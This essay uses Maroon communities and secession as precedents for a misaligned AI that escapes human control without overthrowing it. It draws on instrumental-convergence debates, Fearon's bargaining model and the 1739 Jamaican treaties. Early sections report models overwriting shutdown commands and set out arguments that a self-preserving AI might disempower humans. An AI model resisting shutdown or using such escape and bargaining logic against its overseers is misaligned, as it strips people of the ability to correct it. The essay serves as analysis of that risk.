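# Maroon communities and secession as precedents for escape without overthrow

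## What is escape without overthrow?

Maroons were people who escaped slavery, mostly in the Americas, and lived in lasting independent settlements. The word also covers their descendants. Slaveholding governments usually hunted them, but in 1739 the governor of Jamaica, Britain's richest sugar colony, signed a peace treaty with a Maroon community that his soldiers had failed to defeat. A second community signed soon afterwards. Planters regarded the Maroons as escaped property, but the colony now dealt with them as a party that could hold land and keep an agreement, while slavery continued on the plantations around them.

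The peace is puzzling from either side. A slave society had every reason to deny that flight could succeed, and people who had fought it for years might have been expected to want more than their own freedom. Maroons and breakaway territories both raise the questions of whether a group can escape a stronger power without destroying it, and whether that power will tolerate the escape. More speculatively, the same questions apply to AI systems that might one day resist human control.

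### Flight, secession and overthrow

Historians call flight from slavery marronage, from the Spanish *cimarrón*, a term for cattle that had gone wild. According to the encyclopedia entry *Maroon Societies in the Caribbean*, French commentators early on distinguished petit marronage, a short absence by one person or a few, from grand marronage, which was permanent flight. Grand marronage produced large, self-sustaining communities that defended themselves by guerrilla warfare.

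Planters treated short-term truants and long-term Maroons very differently. According to *Runaway Slaves in Latin America and the Caribbean*, they generally tolerated a few days' truancy to visit a friend or a lover on a neighbouring plantation. They reserved amputation, castration and slow burning for long-term Maroons, and many colonies wrote such penalties into law. The difference makes sense because truants came back to work, while a Maroon community took labour away permanently, posed a military threat, and showed everyone still enslaved that there was somewhere to go. *Maroons and their Communities* quotes the anthropologist Richard Price, who called such communities the antithesis of slavery and also "an embarrassingly visible part of these systems".

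Treaty Maroons were Maroon communities that made peace with a colonial government. Here, "runaways" means people who escaped but did not belong to one of these communities. The difference mattered to runaways because treaty Maroons often agreed to catch them.

Secession is the withdrawal of a territory and its people from a state to form another. Secessionists usually claim the land they already live on, whereas Maroons left the good land to their enslavers and went where soldiers had trouble following. In both cases, the dominant power is the government or slaveholding order from which the group tries to separate, and it remains in place after the group has separated. The group gains autonomy, the ability to run its own affairs without outside correction. Autonomy comes in degrees, and a new country has much more of it than a self-governing province inside a state.

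A group at odds with a dominant power may want better terms within the existing order, such as less work or a say in the laws. It may instead want to leave, or to destroy or take control of that order. Only the last of these aims is overthrow. The Activist History Review (2020) ranks running away just below organized rebellion as a way to resist slaveholders. It also cites the political theorist Neil Roberts, who bases an account of freedom on flight in *Freedom as Marronage*. On that view, leaving is a political act in its own right and need not be treated as a failed revolution.

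These distinctions concern aims, and a group's effects can look quite different from its aims. If enough workers leave a plantation colony, it fails, even if none of them wished it harm. To the people in an estate house, Maroons raiding for tools and livestock looked much like the vanguard of a revolt. Aims also change with opportunity, so a group that stopped at exit may have wanted more, and the people it left behind had to guess what it intended.

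### Where an AI's reasons might stop

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Here, an autonomy-seeking AI is a misaligned AI that reliably acts to become free of human correction but does not aim to rule or remove people. People disagree about whether such a system is likely to exist, and the disagreement centers on an idea called instrumental convergence.

The idea is that very different final goals call for the same intermediate ones. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, repeats a list from earlier writers: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, getting smarter, developing technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if someone switches it off. As a practical example, Carlsmith cites two teams of simple AIs that OpenAI trained to play hide and seek. The training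 rewarded only hiding and finding, yet both teams learned to grab the movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place, because the team that controlled those objects tended to win.

There is also some evidence about shutdown. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on AI scheming, describes a test in which models working through maths problems were told partway to shut themselves down. Some models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly ordered not to. This result bears on whether a model will avoid being turned off in the middle of a task, but it gives almost no evidence about what the model would do if it were free.

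Suppose an AI has reason to avoid shutdown and to gather some resources. The dispute is over whether that reason ends once the AI is safely beyond reach, or extends to disempowering people, that is, taking away their ability to decide their own future.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives the short argument for the second answer. A misaligned AI that is assumed to be able to dominate humanity has a good instrumental reason to do so, and therefore will. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, fill in the steps. An AI with a strong goal of self-preservation must find a way not to be turned off, and people who can turn it off are a danger to it. It may therefore be rational for the AI to make its survival more certain by ending its dependence on people and then making sure they can never disable it. In the extreme case, eliminating them would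 ensure this. The argument starts from the same desire to be left alone that defines an autonomy-seeking AI, and it does not require malice or a wish to rule.

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that the usefulness of power for many of an agent's goals does not show that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that a wide range of AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds no good argument for it.

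He spends much of the paper on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, which looks at first like a proof. It covers, for example, an agent that can either enter a shutdown state, where it stays forever, or enter a room containing several states it can move between. Across every possible shuffling of the rewards among the states, entering the room comes out ahead more often than shutting down, because the room has more places for a high reward to land. So avoiding shutdown is the better choice for "most" goals.

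Thorstad's objections seem to me— 

and philosophers still divide on this — strong against the theorem and weaker against the argument from self-preservation. The theorem counts shuffled versions of an agent, and an agent acts on the goals it has, whatever its shuffled cousins would do. The counting is also easy to turn around. Replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, and by the same arithmetic most agents would walk in and stay there counting sheep. Even if the theorem did show that AIs will avoid shutdown, keeping one's options open is a long way from taking everyone else's away. Thorstad cites another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, for the point that disempowering people might itself close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to deal with.

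Bengio and colleagues do not need the theorem, though. Their argument requires an AI that keeps working to make its survival more certain after it is already fairly safe. An AI that would accept a small remaining risk of shutdown, or that put real weight on people's interests, could stop at escape, but one that cared about survival above all else might not. Asking the AI which kind it is will not help much. Thorstad reports that when he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused on sensible moral grounds, but he concedes that a system bent on disempowering people would be unlikely to announce its plan.

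In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that instrumental convergence has some truth to it but often predicts little, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. It predicts more for agents with a good chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. An AI that could barely escape may therefore call for a different forecast than one that could take complete control, even if their goals are identical.

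### Why consult history

Historical cases can show what happens when a weaker party tries to leave and a stronger one has to choose between fighting it, tolerating it and making terms, though they cannot show what an AI would want. Writers on AI already argue from this kind of history, usually in a sentence or two. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, observe that strong imbalances of power between human groups have generally ended badly for the weaker group. Maroon communities are a useful test of such generalizations because they were much weaker than their opponents, yet some survived for centuries.

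To the objection that most people do not seem especially hungry for power, Carlsmith replies that their circumstances explain a good deal of this. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but nearly everyone would cross the street to collect a cheque for that amount. Maroons who left the plantation order standing may likewise have lacked the means to bring it down, or they may have wanted only to leave. Only the second possibility would be much comfort to anyone thinking about a very capable AI.

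The comparison between Maroons and AIs concerns their strategic positions and does not equate them morally. Slaveholders had no right to hold the people who fled from them. The Maroons' strategic situation does not settle whether an AI could have any comparable claim to freedom from correction.

### Why bargains exist and why they fail

Political scientists' standard way of thinking about such choices comes largely from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon starts from the fact that war destroys lives and wealth. Whatever division of the spoils a war produces, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand and skip the fighting. He then tries to explain why they so often fail to do so.

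Suppose a government and a breakaway community dispute a valley worth 100. If they fight, the government wins the whole valley with probability 0.7, and each side loses 10. War is therefore worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to the government and 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to the community. The government will accept any split that gives it more than 60, and the community will accept any split that leaves it more than 20. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives the government between 60 and 80 to war. These splits form the bargaining range, and its width, 20, is the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting. In general, if one side would win with probability *p*, and war would lose that side *a* and the other side *b*, as fractions of the prize, the range for the first side's share runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*.

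Both sides in this example should settle even though war has a positive expected value for each. Saying that each side expected to gain from a war is therefore not enough to explain it. The weaker side gets something in a settlement because the stronger side would suffer heavy losses defeating it, even if the stronger side doesn't think the weaker side's cause is just.

The result assumes that there is some true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible. Fearon doubts that many disputes are indivisible by nature, since the parties can add payments or link the issue to others. This also applies to exit, even though independence can look all-or-nothing. A community may take land and self-rule, for example, and give up its foreign policy or its right to shelter newcomers.

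Fearon finds two main reasons why rational parties still fail to settle within the range. One is private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or aims and the other cannot check. Suppose the community knows of mountain paths that the government has never mapped, and puts its own chance of winning at 0.6, while the government still puts its own chance at 0.7. The community now values war at 50 and the government at 60. Together they want at least 110 from a valley worth 100, so no split can satisfy both.

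The two sides could agree about the odds of winning and still fight. Suppose the government thinks there is a four-in-five chance that the community would lose 20 from the damage of war, and a one-in-five chance that it would lose only 10. The community would let the government have up to 90 in the first case and up to 80 in the second, so it would accept a demand for 80 either way. A demand for 90 has a four-in-five chance of being accepted and a one-in-five chance of leading to a war worth 60 to the government, for an average of 84. A government that cares only about the average would therefore demand 90, despite the risk of war.

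A community that says it has secret paths and is willing to fight may not be believed, because a community with no secret paths and a great fear of war would say the same thing. Each side has an incentive to misrepresent itself to get better terms, so words alone are weak evidence, and proving an advantage can destroy it. Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff, with far better intelligence, put the odds at even. Japan could not talk the Russians out of their confidence, since they had no reason to believe Japanese claims, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. Sometimes one side can convince the other only by fighting. Fearon adds that a small group may fight a war it expects to lose so that others will think it hard to subdue, and that a large power may refuse a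 small concession because third parties are watching.

The other reason is a commitment problem, in which the parties can see a deal that both prefer to war, but one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it. This can happen even when nobody is misinformed. Suppose the valley yields 10 a year for ten years, and the government is building roads that will raise its chance of victory from 0.7 this year to 0.9 from next year on. If the community fights now, it can expect 20, as before. If it waits, the government can give it at most 10 this year, which is the whole year's yield. After that the community is too weak to gain anything from war, and the government can take the rest. So the community fights now, although both sides would have preferred a deal that gave the community 3 a year for the full ten years, worth 30 to it and 70 to the government. The government might promise this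 sincerely, but nobody can enforce the promise, so the community has no reason to rely on it once the roads are finished.

Fearon stresses that the declining side in such a case fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. The logic also works with the roles reversed. If the group that wants to leave is growing stronger, the dominant power has the reason to strike early, and this version matters most for AI.

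A concession can create the same difficulty when it would strengthen the side that receives it. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some small islands from Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and a costly war followed. An advantage to attacking first can cause similar trouble. If the government would win our valley with probability 0.8 by attacking first, but only 0.55 if the community attacked first, then the government needs at least 70 to keep the peace and the community will let it have at most 65. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages seldom cause wars on their own, and more often narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, leaving less room for other mistakes.

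The model treats each side as a single rational actor, though Fearon acknowledges that irrationality and domestic politics also cause wars. This is a serious limitation in a slave colony, where the planters who profited, the soldiers who died in the hills and the governor who signed were different people. The model also leaves out anyone who cannot inflict losses in a war. A settlement may suit both signatories but do the most harm to others, as the peace of 1739 did to the people still enslaved in Jamaica.

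## How did communities of escaped slaves survive?

In Fearon's model, the weaker side gets a negotiated settlement because the stronger side would lose too much in defeating it. A dozen people who had just escaped from a sugar estate could not threaten such losses, and one competent patrol might kill or capture them all. Richard Price, in *Maroons and their Communities*, describes communities ranging from tiny bands that lasted less than a year to states of several thousand people that lasted for generations. Colonial armies crushed many of them. Those that survived long enough to negotiate with a governor had found ways to stay out of reach, feed themselves, get guns and decide whom to trust, though these aims often conflicted.

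Suriname, a Dutch plantation colony on the north coast of South America, has the fullest records. According to de Groot's *Changing Attitudes*, it had about 400 plantations, 50,000 slaves and 2,000 whites in the early eighteenth century, and more than a tenth of the slaves had run away. That would be over 5,000 people, more than twice the number of whites, although some must have died or come back. Many left in 1712, when a French admiral invaded and the panicking colonists sent their wives and children to hide in the forest with their slaves. The wives and children returned, but many of the slaves stayed and joined the Maroons already there.

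### Ground that slowed armies

A settlement had to be hard to reach. In western Jamaica, Maroons used the Cockpit Country, where rain has worn canyons and sinkholes into the limestone. *Caribbean Zomia*, a student essay that draws on colonial accounts, describes steep-sided hollows joined by glens with narrow entrances, so a column of soldiers had to squeeze through one gap after another. Suriname's Maroons went up fast, rocky rivers, and the soldiers who followed them needed long trains of bearers. Some villages in the Guianas stood in swamps, where the only real path ran under water and the visible ones led to sharpened spikes or quicksand.

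The Great Dismal Swamp, on the border of Virginia and North Carolina, once covered about 2,000 square miles, and its vegetation was too thick for horses or canoes. In Smithsonian magazine's *Deep in the Swamps, Archaeologists Are Finding How Fugitive Slaves Kept Their Freedom*, the archaeologist Daniel Sayers recalls that four people with machetes and loppers once took eight hours to advance 200 feet.

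*Caribbean Zomia* notes that Barbados, which is fairly low-lying, had no Maroons. But Maroons also survived in swamps, which suggests that a refuge worked when its terrain was far harder for soldiers to cross than for people who knew the way, whatever its height. A place that was only inconvenient to reach could fail. Price mentions people who escaped the slave trade on the Upper Guinea coast of West Africa and, in some cases, settled on islands just offshore. Their enemies usually recaptured them en masse within months or years.

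Planters had left this land alone because it lacked basic resources. The Cockpit Country is short of water and good soil, and its Maroons farmed tiny plots along ridges and in crevices. On military expeditions they drank from plants that hold rainwater. The Dismal Swamp had almost no stone for making tools. The places that kept Maroons safe from soldiers also left them short of supplies, which were often easiest to get from a plantation.

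### Food that could stay hidden or move

The political scientist Scott (2009) writes in *The Art of Not Being Governed* that Maroons usually lived by shifting cultivation, clearing a plot, farming it for a while and then moving on. They also foraged, traded and stole. They preferred root crops such as cassava, yams and sweet potatoes, which attract little notice and can stay in the ground until needed. Soldiers can burn or eat a field of ripe grain, but roots are harder to destroy. Where Maroons felt secure, they might also plant bananas, maize or rice, although this gave them more to lose.

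De Groot explains that each Suriname group needed a large area, both for adequate hunting and fishing and so that it could plant elsewhere if soldiers attacked its village. The groups had very little contact with one another. Distance probably helped keep an attack on one group from spreading to the others, but it made a joint campaign difficult.

In *Slavery's Exiles*, a history of maroons in the American South, Diouf (2014) thinks that few people hiding near plantations planted anything, because a garden would have given them away unless it lay among the plots that slaves sometimes planted on marginal land. They gathered nuts and berries, hunted, trapped and fished, but by most accounts this did not provide enough food or variety. Where planters had cleared most of the woods, the hungriest people ate the lizards on fences.

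### Ambush and withdrawal

The Maroons fought in ways that suited their small numbers. In Suriname they attacked in small parties and withdrew quickly, avoided open fields and lured patrols into ambushes, preferably in marshes. They used lookouts and spies, so soldiers rarely surprised them. De Groot adds that they were good shots and seldom wasted powder, probably because they had to steal it. Price describes similar tactics throughout the Americas, with fighters signalling by drum and horn and catching European troops in crossfire.

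A maroon community could survive the loss of its village if it had another refuge and food there. Palisades and secret entrances might delay an attack, but the residents had to be ready to abandon their houses and crops. In 1730, expeditions in Suriname found and destroyed two notorious villages on the Saramaka river. Four years later, the English captured Nanny Town, the main stronghold in Jamaica's eastern mountains, and its people retreated deeper into the hills. Resistance continued after both losses.

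### Friends on the plantations

Maroons relied on people who had not run away. In Suriname they stayed in secret contact with plantation slaves, so someone planning to escape usually knew the route and often had relatives among the Maroons. Price includes white settlers among the Maroons' informants.

Diouf describes this help in the American South. On one Georgia plantation, a woman known as Aunt Suke went to the spring whenever somebody ran away, supposedly to do her laundry, and left old clothes there for them. A white visitor to Georgia noticed that maroons cooked stolen food in the same kitchen night after night, and suspected that the cook who complained loudest about it was helping them. To get past guard dogs, maroons stole from places where they knew the dogs. A man called Jake, who lived in the cane thickets of South Carolina, even slept among the dogs in cold weather to keep warm.

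Maroons also traded with the society they had escaped. *Caribbean Zomia* reports that Jamaican Maroons came down from the hills to exchange weapons for rum and food. The Civil War Monitor's review of Diouf notes that maroons in the American South also worked for white people and sold them goods, and that this was an open secret. A planter who had lost a hog wanted the thief caught, while a neighbour might be paying the same man to cut timber. A model with one actor on each side leaves out these conflicting interests.

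These contacts also made betrayal possible, since anyone who knew the way to a settlement could sell that information. Suriname's government paid 5 florins for a captured Maroon in 1685, 25 in 1698 and later 50.

### What raids brought in

Some necessities were hard to grow or buy. De Groot writes that Suriname's Maroons attacked plantations because they needed weapons, implements and women to survive, though revenge sometimes led to arson and murder. Many of those who escaped soon after landing in the Americas were men, so a settlement could easily have too few women to last beyond one generation. Price points out that raids often reunited families that had formed under slavery. A raid "for women" could therefore mean a husband fetching his wife, as well as a war party taking captives.

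Raids led to pursuit, and even small thefts added up. Diouf describes two men in South Carolina who stole pork, bacon, sixty pounds of flour and molasses, and assorted clothes in one night. Thomas Jefferson's overseer complained that a gang of runaways was taking a young pig or a lamb every day. In 1763 a planter on Sapelo Island, Georgia, advertised that he would treat any black person inside his fences between sunset and sunrise as a robber, and that he had hired an armed white man to shoot them.

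Maroons could reduce the danger by raiding less often. Diouf uses this to explain why they took the apparently absurd risk of leading a live cow or hog off a plantation. They would soon finish a stolen ham, but they could fatten a piglet for months, and between raids there were no fresh tracks for anyone to follow.

### Newcomers and discipline

A new arrival could fight and might bring fresh news of the plantations, but also had to be fed and might be a spy. Turning people away was also risky, because they had already seen the path to the settlement. De Groot reports that Suriname's Maroons took newcomers in but tested them harshly. Men had to prove that they were reliable and learn guerrilla warfare, and both men and women had to submit to strict religious and moral codes under an authoritarian military command.

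*Caribbean Zomia* says that Jamaican Maroons could move freely between bands but executed anyone who planned to return to plantation life. The essay is weak evidence on its own, since it also puts the eastern Maroons in the Cockpit Country, which is in the west. The rule is still plausible, because people who returned to a plantation took the settlement's secrets to the colony rather than to an allied band.

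### The Great Dismal Swamp

Diouf sorts American maroons by how far they went. Borderland maroons lived on the edges of plantations, close to family and to other people's food. In 1838, for example, authorities in Georgia found a trapdoor under a pile of straw in the woods. It covered a den six feet square where a man and a woman had lived for more than a year, close to a road and surrounded by houses and fields. Hinterland maroons went deeper into forests and swamps, where they could form and defend small communities. According to Kirkus Reviews, most of the people in Diouf's book did not stay free.

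Sayers's excavations provide the best evidence about the hinterland. He spent more than ten years digging on a 20-acre island in the interior of the Dismal Swamp, where he found the footprints of seven cabins from between 1660 and 1860. He also recovered 3,604 artefacts, nearly all of them so tiny that the whole collection would fit in a shoebox. He dated the soil by its layering, the styles of the objects in it, and a laboratory method that measures when grains of sand were last exposed to sunlight.

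The finds show that isolation left the islanders short of materials. With no other source of stone, they dug up tools that Native Americans had left behind and reworked them until they were worn to nubs. One arrowhead was already about 6,000 years old when somebody turned it into a knife blade in the seventeenth or eighteenth century. The islanders also jammed pieces of old pottery into post holes to steady their cabins.

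Sayers concludes that large, permanent communities lived in the swamp for ten generations, and that there may have been thousands of maroons in all. The first claim has decent support. A traveller in 1784 heard of runaways who had lived there for thirty years or more, with corn, hogs and fowls, and a former maroon named Charlie, interviewed later in Canada, described whole families that had never seen a white person. The estimate of thousands is much weaker, because Sayers extrapolated to roughly 200 habitable islands after excavating about one per cent of one of them. He also attributes the cabins to maroons partly by elimination, since the documents mention only maroons living in the swamp. He admits that some historians are unconvinced.

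Scott writes that no Maroon community seems to have been self-sufficient. The island came closer than most, but even its soil held bits of gunflint, lead shot, glass and a nail from outside. Cloth, salt or cornmeal would have left no trace, so these finds show only the minimum that its people traded.

The swamp protected maroons less once outsiders began to drain and log it. In 1763 George Washington and his partners formed a company to do both, and they had slaves dig a canal. More canals followed, and slave catchers travelled along them. The lumber business also gave maroons work, because some companies bought roof shingles from them and asked no questions. By the 1850s the journalist Frederick Law Olmsted thought very few maroons remained, but he had stayed near the canals. Sayers finds signs of a thriving community on the island up to the Civil War and almost nothing after it, presumably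 because its people could then leave the swamp.

### Scott's theory of state evasion

Scott's book is mainly about the highlands of Southeast Asia, which he calls Zomia, but he treats Maroons as very similar to the peoples who live there. He argues that many hill peoples whom lowlanders regarded as primitive descended from people who had fled taxes, forced labour and slavery, and that they chose their way of life to keep the state away.

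Scott argues that states leave people ungoverned when they expect governing them to cost more than it brings in. The old lowland kingdoms lived on irrigated rice, which ripens all at once in fixed fields, beside villages full of people whom officials could tax and conscript. People on steep ground are more expensive to reach, and their scattered plots of root crops bring in less revenue because a tax collector cannot easily find the crop, count it or carry it off. The state may demand tribute from them but will not bother to govern them. Scott thinks a loose society without chiefs also helps, because it can split up under pressure and gives a conqueror nobody to rule through.

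Even in his account, evasion has limits. Slave raiders can easily capture a lone family, birds eat the crop in its only field, and one illness can ruin the family, so long-term safety requires a group of at least several families. He describes Karen villagers in Burma who fled the army into the hills and broke up into settlements of seven households or fewer. They lived on forest plants and small hidden plots, and largely gave up schooling, trade and religious observances.

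The historian Lieberman (2010) made the most detailed attack on Scott's theory in *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia*. According to Understanding Society's *Zomia reconsidered* (2010), he accepts that hill peoples shaped their own societies in response to the lowlands, but finds little evidence that many of them had fled from there. He also faults Scott for making little use of Burmese-language sources. Scott thought precolonial courts could not extract grain from more than 300 kilometres away, but Lieberman points to Burmese capitals that drew major rice levies from 700 kilometres away.

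Lieberman's other main objection is that highlanders in Borneo also practised shifting cultivation and spoke many local languages, though no predatory lowland state was pressing on them. Scott reads these traits as defensive, but perhaps people in forested hills live this way whether or not a state threatens them.

Maroons certainly fled, so the complaint about missing evidence of flight does not apply to them. The Borneo objection might, since we cannot tell from a cassava patch why somebody planted it. Suriname offers a rough test. If Maroons there moved their villages and fields because they were being pursued, they should have stayed in one place once the pursuit stopped, and de Groot reports that after the peace treaties they could live in permanent settlements.

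Scott's theory fits the Maroons' farming better than their politics. The Suriname groups survived under strict military command, which is nearly the opposite of a society without chiefs. Their pursuers also had different aims. A king who taxes rice may lose interest in people who have none, but slaveholders wanted the people themselves, and wanted everyone still enslaved to see them caught. The law counted Maroons as stolen property, so owning little did not protect them much, and they had to make pursuit expensive.

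### The price of pursuit

Most Maroons needed the plantations for guns, tools and recruits. A settlement too remote for soldiers to reach would also have been too remote for raids, trade and news, so Maroons had to live where they could reach the planters more easily than the planters could reach them. How long this worked depended largely on how much the colony was willing to spend on pursuing them.

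The National Library of Jamaica's *The Jamaican Maroons* cites an estimate that within forty years the island's colonial Assembly passed 44 acts and spent £240,000, or about £6,000 a year, trying to suppress the Maroons. The planter and historian Bryan Edwards also counted abandoned estates and valuable land that nobody could cultivate among the losses. *After the Treaties* (Sivapragasam 2018) likewise describes the conflict as a barrier to settling the fertile northern parishes. The Assembly could have saved money by ending the expeditions, but planters would still have been afraid to settle near the Maroons, so the colony needed either a victory or an agreement to use that land.

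Suriname's government raised the bounties for capturing runaways and in 1721 made running away punishable by death, but even more people left. Jan Jacob Mauricius, who became governor in 1742, judged that the expeditions against the Maroons had done more harm than good. They had made both the Maroons and the slaves more confident, and had shown the slaves which forest paths led to the Maroons.

War was hard on the Maroons too. Sivapragasam argues that those in Jamaica eventually accepted peace because they felt unable to go on living in a constant state of war, and that the planters did not know this. Their exhaustion was private information in Fearon's sense, since a governor who knew about it could have offered them less.

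## What did the Jamaican treaties of 1739 exchange?

The colony of Jamaica gave the Maroons freedom, land and some self-government, and in return the Maroons agreed to help keep other people enslaved. The two sides also settled minor matters, such as who should keep the hog when two hunting parties met in the woods.

### Two groups of Maroons and an earlier peace

The Leeward Maroons lived in the west of the island. Sivapragasam traces most of them to a revolt on Sutton's estate in 1690, and thinks their leader, Cudjoe, was probably born free, the son of the revolt's leader. The Windward Maroons of the eastern mountains were an older and looser collection of bands. Some of their ancestors had escaped from the Spanish, who held Jamaica until England conquered it in 1655. Quao commanded one group. Nanny, now a National Heroine of Jamaica, led another, though colonial records contain very little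 about her.

Historians call the fighting of the 1730s the First Maroon War. According to the National Library of Jamaica, Maroon oral history describes a single war of about 84 years, starting in 1655, while the colonial archives suggest one of about ten years. Most of the fighting in the 1730s took place in the east. Sivapragasam points out that Cudjoe's people also raided plantations and that a shortage of water forced them to choose their battles, though some writers have concluded that they were less warlike.

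The colony's best-known success was the capture of Nanny Town. Two early writers, Charles Leslie and Bryan Edwards, claimed that the militia killed hundreds of Maroons there, and most historians have accepted this. According to Maroon tradition, only a few died. Sivapragasam found that the officer concerned, Captain Dwarris, told the colony's elected Assembly that he had captured six people and shot two more, whose bodies a river carried away. An officer reporting a victory has reason to exaggerate it, so I find his low figure much more believable than the hundreds. The Maroons soon retook the town, and it changed hands several times.

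The colony had made terms with Maroons before. Soon after the English conquest, a Maroon leader called Juan Lubolo raided the capital and set fire to it. An English officer suggested offering him terms, as the Spanish had done with the Maroon leader Yanga in Mexico in 1609. Lubolo accepted and changed sides, and the former Spanish governor decided there was no point in fighting on for the island. The English gave Lubolo's men land and paid them to hunt recent runaways and the followers of another Maroon leader, Juan de Serras. Lubolo later died in an ambush, and his land soon passed to a planter family.

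De Serras also signed a peace, but he used it to arm his men and then went back to war. By the 1730s, the colony had therefore seen Lubolo become a useful ally and de Serras use a truce to get stronger. Many terms of its later treaties look designed to secure the first result and prevent the second, although no document quite proves that anyone had the two men in mind.

### How the two sides came to terms

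In 1736 Tobias Finch reported to the Assembly that completely subduing the Maroons would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Planters suspected that Spanish Cuba was sending the Maroons powder and arms. They also had some reason to fear that Cudjoe's Maroons and the Windward Maroons would unite. Cudjoe had reportedly turned away one party of Windward Maroons because he could not feed them, but by 1739 a Captain Cuffee had joined him from the east with 100 armed men.

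In July 1738 Jamaica was still preparing to use force. British History Online lists acts that the colony passed that month to build barracks, cut roads and form free black, mixed-race and Indian men into companies "for destroying the rebellious Negroes". Only months later, the governor, Edward Trelawny, authorised Colonel John Guthrie of the militia to offer Cudjoe peace.

Guthrie first attacked and captured Cudjoe's Town, but Cudjoe retreated further into the Cockpit Country, where Guthrie admitted he could gain no advantage over him. After a skirmish, Guthrie proposed terms. Cudjoe suspected a trick and did not respond. After a second meeting he agreed to talk, on condition that Guthrie stay there peaceably for ten days while a message went to the governor.

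Trelawny and Cudjoe disagreed most about people who had recently escaped. Trelawny was willing to free Cudjoe and anyone born in the woods, but he could not yet bring himself to free people who had fled their masters. Cudjoe insisted on freedom for all his fighters. The governor and his Council then told Guthrie and his deputy, Francis Sadler, to press for what they could get and, failing that, to make a treaty "upon the best Terms they can". The treaty granted Cudjoe's demand for his fighters' freedom.

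According to the planter Edward Long, Cudjoe was in a much weaker position than the white inhabitants realised when Guthrie made his offer. Cudjoe told Long decades later that his people had been surrounded, their provisions destroyed, and that famine and constant attacks had reduced them to misery. Long is our only source for this admission, and as a planter he might have liked the idea that the colony had nearly won. But Maroon oral history also describes people eating raw food for fear that smoke would give them away, and Guthrie had just taken their main town, so I think Cudjoe's account is probably true in outline.

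Private information seems to have helped produce this settlement, though it can also prevent one. The government overestimated its opponent and demanded less than it might have. If Guthrie had known about the hunger, he might well have kept attacking.

The Council's own minutes show that the colony made the offer of peace, although planters later said that the Maroons had begged for it. Robert Dallas, writing more than half a century later, described Cudjoe kissing Guthrie's feet and asking for pardon. Some historians think the colony invented this scene to save face, but they may be too quick to dismiss it, because Sadler was there and also reported that Cudjoe fell at Guthrie's feet several times. Sadler added that Cudjoe danced, played antics and hugged Guthrie, which sounds less like surrender.

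Cudjoe made peace on 1 March 1739, but the treaty's printed heading, which Black Agenda Report reproduces, gives the year as 1738. Zips (1996), in *Laws in Competition*, explains that until the Calendar Act of 1751 the English year began on 25 March, so 1 March still belonged to the old year. The negotiators' commission from the king, which the University of New Brunswick transcribes, is dated 24 February 1738 for the same reason. No ship could have crossed the Atlantic in the five days between the commission and the treaty, so someone in Jamaica must have issued the commission in the king's name.

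The date of Quao's treaty is less certain. The National Library gives 23 December 1739, but also says that the colony made its offer about four months after Cudjoe's peace, which would be around July. Sivapragasam dates the treaty to 1740, but cites a letter of 30 June 1739 for the governor's remarks on the signing. The sides may have agreed in the summer and completed the formalities later, but that is a guess.

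### The fifteen Leeward articles

Article 1 ended hostilities for ever, and Article 2 put Cudjoe and his people in "a perfect State of Freedom and Liberty". Article 2 made a partial exception for anyone who had joined them in the past two years, who could either return to their owners with a full pardon or stay under Cudjoe's authority. Article 3 gave the community 1,500 acres to hold for ever around Cudjoe's Town, which the British had renamed Trelawny Town. Sivapragasam's figures for 1740 imply about 300 Leeward Maroons, or roughly five acres each.

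Article 4 let the Maroons raise livestock and grow coffee, ginger, tobacco and cotton, but did not mention sugar, the planters' main crop. They could sell their produce to the colonists, but had to apply to a magistrate for a licence each time they brought it to market. Article 5 required them all to live within the bounds of Trelawny Town. They could hunt anywhere more than three miles from a settlement or livestock pen, and if their hunters met other hunters, the two parties had to divide the hogs equally.

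Two articles dealt with enslaved people who came into Maroon hands. Article 10 required Cudjoe to return at once anyone his men had taken since the start of the latest expedition. Article 9 required him to send anyone who later ran away from an owner and fell into his hands to the nearest magistrate, and the colony would pay whoever made the delivery.

The Maroons also owed military service. Article 6 required Cudjoe and his successors to do their best to "take, kill, suppress or destroy" rebels anywhere on the island, alone or with the governor's men, unless the rebels accepted the same terms. Article 7 required them to help repel any foreign invasion under the British commander's orders.

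Other articles gave the colony access to the town. The Maroons had to clear wide roads to two neighbouring parishes, and a third if possible, and keep them open (Article 13). Two white men chosen by the governor were to live with them permanently to maintain "a friendly Correspondence" (Article 14). Cudjoe also had to visit the governor once a year if asked (Article 11).

The treaty limited Cudjoe's authority. He could punish crimes among his own people with any penalty short of death, but had to bring capital cases before a justice of the peace, for a trial equal to that of other free black people (Article 12). The colony had final authority over disputes between Maroons and white colonists (Article 8). A Maroon injured by a white man could only apply to an officer or magistrate, whereas Cudjoe had to hand over any Maroon who injured a white person.

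Article 15 of the treaty with Cudjoe named him commander for life and listed four successors: Accompong, Johnny, Cuffee and Quaco. After they had all died, the governor would appoint the leader. The head of the treaty names all five men. They kept command for themselves and gave away the right of later Maroons to choose their own leaders, which probably seemed a minor concession in 1739.

### Harsher terms for the Windward Maroons

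Quao's treaty has fourteen articles and covers much the same ground, usually less generously.

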